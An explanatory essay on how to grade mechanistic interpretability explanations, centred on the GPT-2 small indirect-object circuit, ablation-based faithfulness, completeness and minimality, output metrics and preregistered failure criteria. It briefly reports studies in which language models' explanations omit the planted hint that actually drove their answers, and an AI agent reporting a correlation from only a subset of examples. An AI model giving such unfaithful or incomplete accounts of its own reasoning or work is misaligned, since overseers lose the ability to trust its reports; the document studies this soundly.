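# How to grade an interpretability explanation when no one knows the true mechanism

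## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and why the true mechanism is unknown

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it produces its outputs. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which of those parts produce a behaviour and what each one computes. For example, a researcher might claim that a couple of dozen components in a language model detect when a name occurs twice in a sentence, and that the model's choice of the next word depends on them.

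Such a claim can be wrong, and for nearly every network of interest, researchers have no ground truth to check it against. Ground truth here means independent knowledge of the method the network uses. People write the training procedure, but that procedure sets the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes), and nobody decides what method the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. A grader therefore has to rely on indirect tests. Understanding what those tests measure requires a basic picture of the network and of exactly what an explanation claims about it.

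### Inside a transformer

Most mechanistic explanations are about transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

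In between, each token position has its own running vector, a list of numbers that starts out encoding the token and its place in the text. This is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated it as a shared channel: every component reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. For layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step,

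h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the stream, Attn and MLP are the layer's two kinds of component, and h′ is the stream once the attention result has gone in. Because every step is an addition, the stream at the end equals the starting vectors plus everything the components have added along the way. A researcher can then ask how much of a given logit came from a given component.

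Only attention moves information from one token position to another. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then adds up the value vectors from all these positions in proportion to their weights and writes the result into the stream. Researchers say a head "attends to" the positions with the most weight. Which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are separate, so an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position alone. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

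A model can be described as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry those values to other nodes. A node's value on a given input is its activation. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that an explanation claims produces a behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. A node can be a whole layer, one head, one neuron (a single coordinate inside an MLP), or a feature, which is a direction or other shape in activation space associated with a concept.

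### The behaviour, the place and the algorithm

An explanation must first define the behaviour, in practice with a set of prompts and a number that scores the network's answers to them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the explanation into a "where", which is the circuit, and a "what", which is an algorithm simpler than the network, with its own variables and steps. A mapping links the two by specifying which activations count as each value of each variable.

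Their example is a vision network that recognises rectangles. An explanation might be that certain modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component performs a logical AND to confirm that there are four right angles. For the mapping to be consistent, running the network one step and then translating its activations into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm one step.

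Some researchers find a circuit and then try to interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for a place where the network might carry it out.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is an example researchers still return to. The team studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. After the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The team generated its sentences from 15 templates, most of them about one person giving something to another, and filled in names, places and objects at random.

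The model's score was its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Yet the probability it gave to that name averaged only 49%. The logit difference ignores every other word the model might have produced, so the explanation covers only the model's choice between the two names.

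A person could do the task in three steps: find the names so far, cross out any that appears twice, and give the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly the same thing using a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
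| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Do the same job by way of the Previous Token Heads' record |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At the last word, turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
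| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Take over the copying if a researcher disables the Name Mover Heads |

The team found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's input to one destination with the input it would have sent on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference fell. When a head mattered, they studied what it did. The Name Mover Heads, for example, put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the team computed what each would write if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

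The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has more than twice the effect of the name on the logit difference. The three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect this, because "Strike out the name that occurs twice" suggests that the heads pass on only the name.

The explanation also has gaps, most of which Wang and colleagues point out themselves. They did not analyse the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. They did not work out how the Induction Heads come to supply a position. They only guess that the Negative Name Mover Heads hedge against heavily penalised mistakes. They call three of the 26 heads "fuzzy" because their attention is so blurred. Despite these gaps, the circuit on its own reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference.

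### Why the weights do not settle it

Anyone can download GPT-2 small, record every activation and change any of them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find it paradoxical that researchers have complete knowledge of the system at the lowest level and still do not understand it. They explain this with three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level concerns the goal of a computation, the algorithmic level the representations and steps that achieve it, and the implementation level the machinery that carries out those steps. The weights fully specify the implementation, since they fix which matrices multiply which vectors. The IOI explanation belongs to the algorithmic level, and nothing in the weights marks which numbers make up a variable or where one step ends and the next begins.

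Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore can't assume that each neuron is one variable, and have to posit the variables before they can look for them. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so that features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough dimensions for all its features.

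We can't identify a network's algorithm from its outputs, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues found that even in very small networks, several incompatible explanations can pass the same causal tests.

Researchers disagree about whether there is one right explanation to look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is an ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of its own learned structures, though they grant that the most useful explanation depends on how much precision its user needs. Barez and colleagues are more doubtful, and point out that a label such as "previous-token copier" may reflect a subjective human choice. The dispute matters less for grading than it might seem, because even if several descriptions of a network are acceptable, many others are false, and a test has to be able to reject them.

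Neuroscience has a similar problem. Jonas and Kording (2017) argued in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that even with vast datasets on the brain, researchers could not tell whether their insights were correct. So they tried popular neuroscience methods on a classical microprocessor, which people already understand at every level.

### Plausible explanations and true ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against judging an explanation by whether it makes sense, which is tempting when the true mechanism is unknown. They separate plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process), and an explanation can have either without the other.

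They imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Mistaking them for the model's reasons could be serious in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the model's reasons, may be worse off than with no account.

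The IOI explanation deserves the same suspicion, because its three steps are what a person would do. That makes the explanation appealing, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 small follows those steps.

Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of the assessment, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They would also keep out "gold labels", the answers that people consider correct, because an explanation should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. In later work on IOI, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits for the task agree with GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it gets wrong. Perfect agreement is too much to expect, because any simplification loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted to measure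 how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" to mean something else. Their faithfulness score is the share of the network's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. To ablate activations is to replace them so that they no longer carry information about the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement in outputs "behavioural faithfulness", and reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for an explanation whose intermediate steps match the model's own. A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when the explanation that goes with it is wrong.

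### Why experts' labels cannot fill the gap

Some researchers treat published circuits as ground truth, but these could be wrong even when the specialists who found them studied the model closely. *MechRL* (2026) describes a method in which reinforcement-learning agents search for circuits, and one of its checks measures how much of a published, human-found circuit the agents recover. The argument is that people found those circuits without the agents' reward, so recovering them shows that the agents have captured the real mechanism. That independence makes a match less likely to be a by-product of the reward, but it doesn't show that the published circuit is correct.

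In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, work out the roles of components in six published circuits, and compared its answers with the experts' labels. Where the two differed, the experts were not always right. One attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, had the published label "previous-token head", but on 150 samples of general text, the head gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

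Agreement with the experts was also hard to interpret, because it may have come partly from having seen a famous paper. When the team asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it could list the heads and their roles from memory. Memory probably doesn't fully explain the agreement, since the agent's accuracy fell when the team scrambled the experimental results heavily enough.

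Some evidence supports expert labels. Haklay and colleagues also swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In all five circuits where they tried this, heads that experts had grouped together were more nearly interchangeable than heads grouped at random. A published label is still a hypothesis, and researchers should test it as they would a new one.

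### The families of tests

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists, among the field's unsolved problems, how to validate explanations without relying on researchers' intuition. Six kinds of tests partly address this problem. Removal tests ablate parts of the network to see whether the proposed circuit can produce the behaviour alone and whether the behaviour suffers without it. Swapping tests exchange activations that the explanation treats as equal and check whether the output matches what the explanation implies. Prediction tests use the explanation to forecast the network's behaviour on held-out inputs, which were not used to find or adjust it. Compression tests measure how much the explanation shortens a full description of the behaviour. Comparison tests set an explanation's score beside those of random circuits and rival explanations, because a good score means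 little if almost any explanation would get it. Finally, researchers can run these tests on networks whose mechanism they already know, to find out whether a wrong explanation would pass.

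## Stating the explanation so that a test can fail it

Before running any of these tests, a grader has to turn the explanation into a claim that some result could contradict. For example, the informal claim that one of the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small "copies the name" leaves unclear which texts it covers, how much of the output depends on the head, and whether the head copies names in general or only the correct name in an IOI sentence. A defender could reply that another head had taken over if ablating this one made no difference, or that the sentence was unusual if the head copied a wrong name.

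*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the main obstacle in the field is a lack of clear, falsifiable hypotheses. One of its examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Other researchers had found that many saliency methods produce nearly the same map after all the network's parameters are reset, and that an edge detector, which has no access to the network, often produces a similar one. Many of these convincing maps would therefore have looked much the same whatever the network had learned.

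Loose wording is still common. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 compare 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. For example, an ablation experiment supports "ablating these heads degrades performance" but not "these heads perform the IOI task", which can suggest that no other part of the model contributes. The share fell to 47% when the team excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". They stress that these figures measure wording and that the findings themselves may be sound.

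### One claim in five forms

A researcher can state the claim about the name-copying head in at least five ways, and each permits different tests. The figures in the numerical estimate are invented.

| Form | The claim | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | This head and the 25 others in the IOI circuit, with the connections between them, produce the model's preference for the correct name | Ablate everything else, or ablate the head |
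| Algorithm with a mapping | A variable R is the name that occurs only once. The Name Mover Heads' output at the last word carries R, and the model answers with R | Swap in that output from another sentence and see whether the answer changes to match |
| Text label | "Attends to a name and raises that name's logit" | Use the label to predict what the head does on new text |
| Numerical estimate | By a calculation from the weights, ablating this head lowers the average logit difference by 0.5, give or take 0.1 | Measure the drop |
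| Proof | On every sentence the templates can generate, the logit difference is at least b, by an argument that relies on the head's copying | Check the proof, then compare b with the measured minimum and the proof's length with the work of running every sentence |

The circuit form covers only which parts matter. Even if the logit difference persists when a researcher ablates everything else, the heads might only be passing on a position while a later component does the copying. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. To establish the role, they advise researchers to state the operation and work out where and when its effects should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. If the heads copy names, replacing "Mary" with "Alice"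 in their output should raise the logit of "Alice" and leave the logit of "flowers" roughly unchanged.

The algorithm form makes that kind of prediction, but only if the mapping is right. Three heads share the copying, so R has to correspond to their joint output. A claim that R corresponds to a single head's output could fail the swap even though that head does copy names.

A text label is easy to write, but it is hard to specify exactly what it means. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a label predicts where a component is active, this shows that the label separates texts that activate the component from texts that do not. It does not show how the component affects the output.

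An estimate can expose omissions that a label would miss, because the calculation predicts the drop correctly only if it includes the Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over part of the work. An experiment can't contradict a valid proof, so the grader judges the proof by how much it establishes. A poor explanation gives a low b, or a proof no shorter than running the model on every sentence.

### The behaviour and the inputs

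A claim also needs to state the range of inputs it covers, because two claims can fit a narrow range equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron's activation makes the model choose the masculine article "el". "Detects doctors" and "detects men" fit the neuron equally well on that data, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two labels.

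On the IOI templates, the claims that a Name Mover Head "copies the name that occurs once" and that it "copies whichever name it attends to" also make nearly the same predictions, because these heads mostly attend to the name that occurs once. A grader should therefore ask for inputs on which the candidate claims predict different outputs.

But a claim with a wider range is easier to refute. Lee and colleagues cite a feature that researchers linked to refusals in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to web text. This result refutes a claim about refusals in general, but not one restricted to chats. Researchers who state the range before testing can't switch to the narrower claim after seeing the results.

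### The output measure

The next choice is how to compare the network's original output with its output after an ablation or a swap. Four measures are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair of outputs. Suppose that on one sentence the full network gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, "John" 1.4% and all other words together 49.6%, while the circuit alone gives them 24.5%, 0.7% and 74.8%.

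The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so it is ln 35, or about 3.56, in both cases. The circuit therefore gets a perfect score on this measure, which ignores all other words.

Accuracy is also unchanged if the grader counts only the choice between the names. It doesn't measure how strongly the circuit favours a name, so a circuit that barely favoured "Mary" would score just as well.

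Loss, the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, doubles from 0.71 to 1.41. It does not measure how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong words.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

KL = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the full network's probability for word w and q(w) the circuit's. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Here it is about 0.15, assuming that the other words keep their relative shares. KL takes no account of which answer is correct, and it counts changes that have nothing to do with the claim. A circuit that chooses perfectly between names can have a poor KL because it no longer predicts whether a name or "the" comes next.

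Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe an invented medical case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* in which the choice of metric determines whether auditors accept a claim. A study claims that certain components make a model label descriptions of possible heart attacks as urgent, and it measures success only by the probability of "urgent". The auditors approve of its data and reproduce its main plots. But when they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have a negligible or negative effect, so the auditors reject the claim.

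That verdict is right if the hospital acts on whichever label has the higher logit. If it sends an alert whenever the probability of "urgent" passes a threshold, the right measure is that probability. The measure has to match the behaviour in the claim, and the researchers should name it before they see the results.

### Average performance or every output

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must account for a network's average performance or for its output on every input. Those who prefer the average argue that noise doesn't need explaining. Even a network with random weights produces a definite output on each input, and matching them all would mean explaining a network that does nothing interesting. The average loss is also usually closer to what people care about.

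Very different outputs can have the same average loss. Suppose a network outputs sin(x), and a researcher tests it on inputs spread evenly over a full cycle, where the target is always 0. The mean squared error is 1/2. If the network outputs cos(x) after an ablation, the error is still 1/2, so the explanation gets a perfect score on average loss even though nearly every output has changed.

Defenders of the average reply that the researcher has picked the wrong behaviour. They say that a researcher explaining why the network tracks sin(x) should score the distance from sin(x), a test the cosine fails. They add that an explanation can match every output and still be incomplete. If three components contribute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x), either sin(x) component alone reproduces the total exactly, but an explanation that names only that component misses the other two.

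The reply works when researchers know what the network is tracking, but that is often what they are trying to find out. Comparing outputs input by input takes little work and would catch both the cosine and errors that cancel in an average, so the comparison is worth reporting even when the average is the main score.

### The baseline of a normalised score

Researchers often convert a loss into a percentage recovered:

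recovered = (baseline loss − tested loss) / (baseline loss − full-network loss)

There is more than one way to choose the baseline, which represents having no explanation. Suppose a network sorts texts into two equally common classes. It is always 98.8% confident and is right 95.7% of the time, so its loss is about 0.2. Ablating everything outside the proposed circuit raises the loss to 0.3.

One possible baseline is to give each class equal probability, which has a loss of about 0.7. The score is then (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 80%. Another is to shuffle the network's answers among the texts, which leaves them just as confident but right only half the time. The loss is then about 2.2, and the score is (2.2 − 0.3) / (2.2 − 0.2), or 95%. The circuit is the same in both cases, and the ablation raises the loss by the same 0.1.

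A high baseline also brings the scores of rival explanations closer together. A worse circuit with a loss of 0.4 would score 60% against the even guess and 90% against the shuffled answers. Some researchers get the baseline by ablating the whole network, and that baseline also depends on the kind of ablation. The percentage can exceed 100 or fall below zero, so it is not literally a fraction of the behaviour explained. Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit has an implicit baseline of zero, meaning no preference between the names. A grader who has all three raw numbers can recompute the score with any baseline.

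### Naming in advance what would count against a claim

Several researchers in 2026 wrote down their conditions for failure before they looked at the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four pass marks for a description of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. The KL divergence between the description and the model had to be below 0.0001, and the mean squared difference between their weights below 0.001. The correlation between predicted and measured effects had to exceed 0.99 for both patching and ablating single components.

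The divergence was 1.74 times the limit, so the model clearly failed that test. It passed the other three, but as McCann acknowledges, it could hardly have failed them. McCann had built the description from the model's own weights, and the method of predicting the effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. When McCann applied the description to separately trained copies of the network, the correlations were only 0.52–0.69. Even a pass mark fixed in advance means little if the prediction and the measurement come from the same calculation.

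In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a language model that explains its answer draws on what actually caused the answer, and added a control that could expose a false positive. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models pick that option 64–68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that represented the expert's choice, and altered it to see whether the explanation changed.

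Before opening the test data, Eftekharizadeh required three things:

- The effect had to be distinguishable from zero.
- A control direction, which Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels, had to produce less than half of it.
- The control's own effect had to be close to zero.

All three models failed. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the expert's choice very well (R² of 0.95) and had a larger effect than a random direction, but the control reproduced 61–76% of that effect. A fourth model passed on one measure, but this may not mean much because the intervention and the control changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem instead of adjusting the rule.

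Eftekharizadeh treats a failure as "not established", because the explanation might use the expert's choice by some other route. That is fair, but it means that a single experiment of this kind can refute only the narrow claim about this direction, not the broad claim that the model's explanation somehow draws on the expert's choice.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on shortcuts in the data that researchers use to score text labels, also had decision rules for its follow-up analyses. Under these rules, the shortcut turned up again in 500 further features of GPT-2, but the verdict for Google's Gemma model was "no position leak".

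### Audit checklists

Other proposals would hold every paper to a common standard. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions. For each core assumption, authors would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it, and discuss what follows if it is false.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind the IOI paper's explanation. The circuit must include every relevant pathway, patching must not activate parallel ones, and the logit difference must capture the behaviour. They write that Wang and colleagues never addressed the concern about parallel pathways. This seems too harsh, since Wang and colleagues reported such a pathway, the Backup Name Mover Heads. But if they had listed their assumptions explicitly, it would have been clear that this finding undermines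 one of them.

Lin and Liu also audited ten papers and found no falsifiability test in any of them, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the field. In another audit, of 30 papers, they report that none had a section on such assumptions. However, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so this is weak evidence about the full papers.

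Lan and colleagues had a language model check a toy explanation of an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit against a ten-point checklist, looking for evidence on each point. The explanation passed eight points and failed two because it did not report results for several random seeds or explore ties when removing components. A tool like this can only check what the writer reported.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had AI agents run the code as well. They applied yes-or-no checklists to 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. Over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the results supported the conclusions. These rates are high partly because a single failure in three runs counted as a failure.

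When the agents could run the code, they agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgements, compared with about 45% on average when they could not. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original researcher, itself an AI agent, had used only a subset of the examples.

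## Removing the rest of the network: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

If a circuit produces a behaviour, the behaviour should survive when a researcher ablates everything else in the network. Passing this test is weak evidence on its own, because a circuit can pass while leaving out parts that the network also uses. Wang and colleagues therefore graded their 26-head IOI circuit on faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers have kept these names but don't always define them the same way.

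### The three criteria

Let M be the full network, C the circuit, and F(C) the average score on the task after ablating everything outside C. For IOI, F is the mean logit difference. C∖K is the circuit minus the parts in a set K, and M∖K is the network minus the same parts.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is some subset K of the other parts for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

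The completeness test removes subsets K because a network may contain redundant circuits. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and answers correctly if either of them does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that names only C₁ misses half the mechanism. Setting K = C₁ reveals the omission, because the circuit minus K is empty and can't do the task, while the network minus K still has C₂ and can.

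Redundancy also complicates the test for minimality. If a circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, removing one part of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still works. A researcher who removed parts one at a time would conclude that every part was superfluous. To see that the parts of C₁ matter, the researcher has to remove C₂ first.

So both criteria call for a search, but completeness is harder to establish. Minimality needs only one suitable K for each part. Completeness has to hold for every K, and 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, which is too many to test in practice. Researchers can disprove completeness by finding one subset that fails, but they can't prove it by testing only some of them.

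### How the IOI circuit scored

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, below the full model's 3.56, which gave it a faithfulness score of 87%.

For completeness, they chose K in three ways. Random subsets gave small gaps between circuit and network, and so did removing a whole class of heads. A greedy search, which built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The team acknowledged that the circuit fails the most challenging tests. The sets found by the greedy search usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

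Every head passed the minimality test because, for some K, it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. This is a low threshold, about 0.04 compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

The team also tested a simpler circuit, which kept 13 of the 26 heads and left out, among others, all the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it looked at least as good as the full explanation. The milder completeness tests favoured the full explanation. When the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the network and the simpler circuit, the network kept far more of its performance. The greedy search, the hardest completeness test, did not separate the two explanations, because it found similarly large gaps for both.

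### Circuits that satisfy the formulas and miss the point

In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván built toy networks in which the formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality don't match the ordinary meanings of those words. In one network, node A does the task perfectly, a second node always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The network adds up all three outputs, so the constants cancel. Ablating a node sets its output to zero.

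| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The two constant nodes together contribute nothing, yet the circuit that includes them counts as minimal, because removing either one alone makes the sum wrong. Removing both would do no harm, but the criterion tests only one part at a time. If a researcher redraws the graph with the two constants merged into one node, the same circuit stops being minimal, although the network computes exactly what it did before. Niels and Iván take this as a strong reason to calculate minimality for every subset of parts, which would bring back the impossible search.

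The last row is also odd, because the circuit of A and +1 is "incomplete" and the researcher can make it complete by removing something from it. This happens because the completeness criterion includes faithfulness as a special case. When K is empty, the formula compares the circuit with the full network, so an unfaithful circuit can never be complete. When K is the whole circuit, the formula compares the network without the circuit to a network with everything ablated, to test whether it performs as badly. Some later researchers test completeness with this comparison alone.

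In another of the toy networks, node B₁ does part of the task and suppresses a backup, B₂, which takes over only if someone ablates B₁. A circuit that includes B₁ but not B₂ describes everything the network does on an ordinary input, but it fails completeness because the full network can still do the task without B₁ and the circuit can't. Niels and Iván think there are arguments on both sides about whether a circuit should have to include its backups. The answer seems to depend on the claim being made about the circuit. An account of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name can leave backups out, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about them.

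Backups can also mislead a researcher about which components produce a behavior. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where the first rock breaks it but the second would have broken it otherwise. When they replaced the activations of each group of heads in GPT-2 with values from another prompt, the backups appeared to matter more than the Name Mover Heads, by 0.74 to 0.14. They then averaged over tests that also held some of the later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate. The Name Mover Heads now scored higher than the backups, by 1.16 to 0.60.

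### Six choices in an ablation test

Even faithfulness, the simplest criterion, can be measured in several ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices a researcher has to make when measuring it. No two of the seven earlier studies they looked at had made the same six choices. They then varied three of them on the IOI circuit.

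| Choice | Options | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, a head's separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or features | Not measured |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Substantially higher with edges than with nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, the mean, or the value from another input | Lower with another input's value than with the mean |
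| Token positions | Every position alike, or the positions the circuit specifies | Lower when treating every position alike |
| Direction | Destroy information on a normal prompt, or restore it on an altered one | Not measured |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Not measured |

Ablating a node sends the replacement value to every later component, whereas ablating an edge sends it to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. A node test keeps every connection between the surviving nodes, including edges that aren't in the explanation, which can inflate the score. In this case, however, the edge test gave the higher score. Ablating edges at the positions specified in the circuit, the test closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, gave a median score well over 100%.

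A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full network does. The usual reason, given in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), is that the parts outside the circuit suppress the behaviour on balance, so ablating them strengthens it. Like a score of 80%, a score above 100% shows that the circuit and the network differ. It is also evidence that the explanation has left out something with a real effect.

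Such scores still appear in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes a circuit for learning labels from examples in the prompt. A version with 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label, and the final version, with 189 heads, did better than the intact model. The test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit only at the position of the query, the item the model had to label. Every other position ran as normal, including those of the example labels, so the test was easier to pass than one that also ablates heads at the earlier positions.

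The replacement value matters because each option removes different information. Setting a component to zero removes everything it carries. Replacing it with a mean keeps whatever is constant across the dataset, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Resampling replaces it with a value from another input, which brings in that input's details. On the IOI circuit, resampling gave a lower score than the mean, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes (p = 0.00001), not for edges.

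Miller and colleagues found a more extreme case in a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the language model Pythia-2.8B. Ablating the whole model with means reduces its accuracy to chance, about one third. Ablating it by resampling reduces its accuracy to 0%, because the replacement values always come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and they point to that sport instead. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling, far below its score with means. This doesn't refute the original work, since the researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and had not set out to find a full circuit.

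The faithfulness score of a third circuit, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, also varied a great deal with the ablation method. The researchers who discovered the circuit had resampled nodes. Miller and colleagues write that those researchers might have trusted it significantly less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had replaced edges with means. Keeping the circuit only at the token positions its discoverers specified gave low scores, which suggests that the model performs important computation at other positions.

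The last two choices, direction and set, determine what the test measures. On a normal prompt, ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is enough, while ablating the circuit tests whether the network needs it. A researcher can also run an altered prompt, for example one with different names, restore the circuit's activations from the normal prompt, and check whether the right answer returns. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a looser test of whether the circuit is enough, because the restored information can travel through edges that aren't in the circuit.

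The IOI score also depended on some details outside the list. It was higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when it came second, and it rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the means. Wang and colleagues had used around seven per template.

### What an average hides

Suppose that on two prompts the full network's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. There are two natural ways to turn these into a percentage. The first is to average and then divide:

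(3 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 100%

The second is to divide and then average:

(3/4 + 2/1) / 2 = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

The circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other, but the first figure makes it look perfect and the second makes it look as if it overshoots overall. The average size of the error is 1, which is 40% of the network's average logit difference of 2.5. A grader would learn more from this average error than from either of the first two figures.

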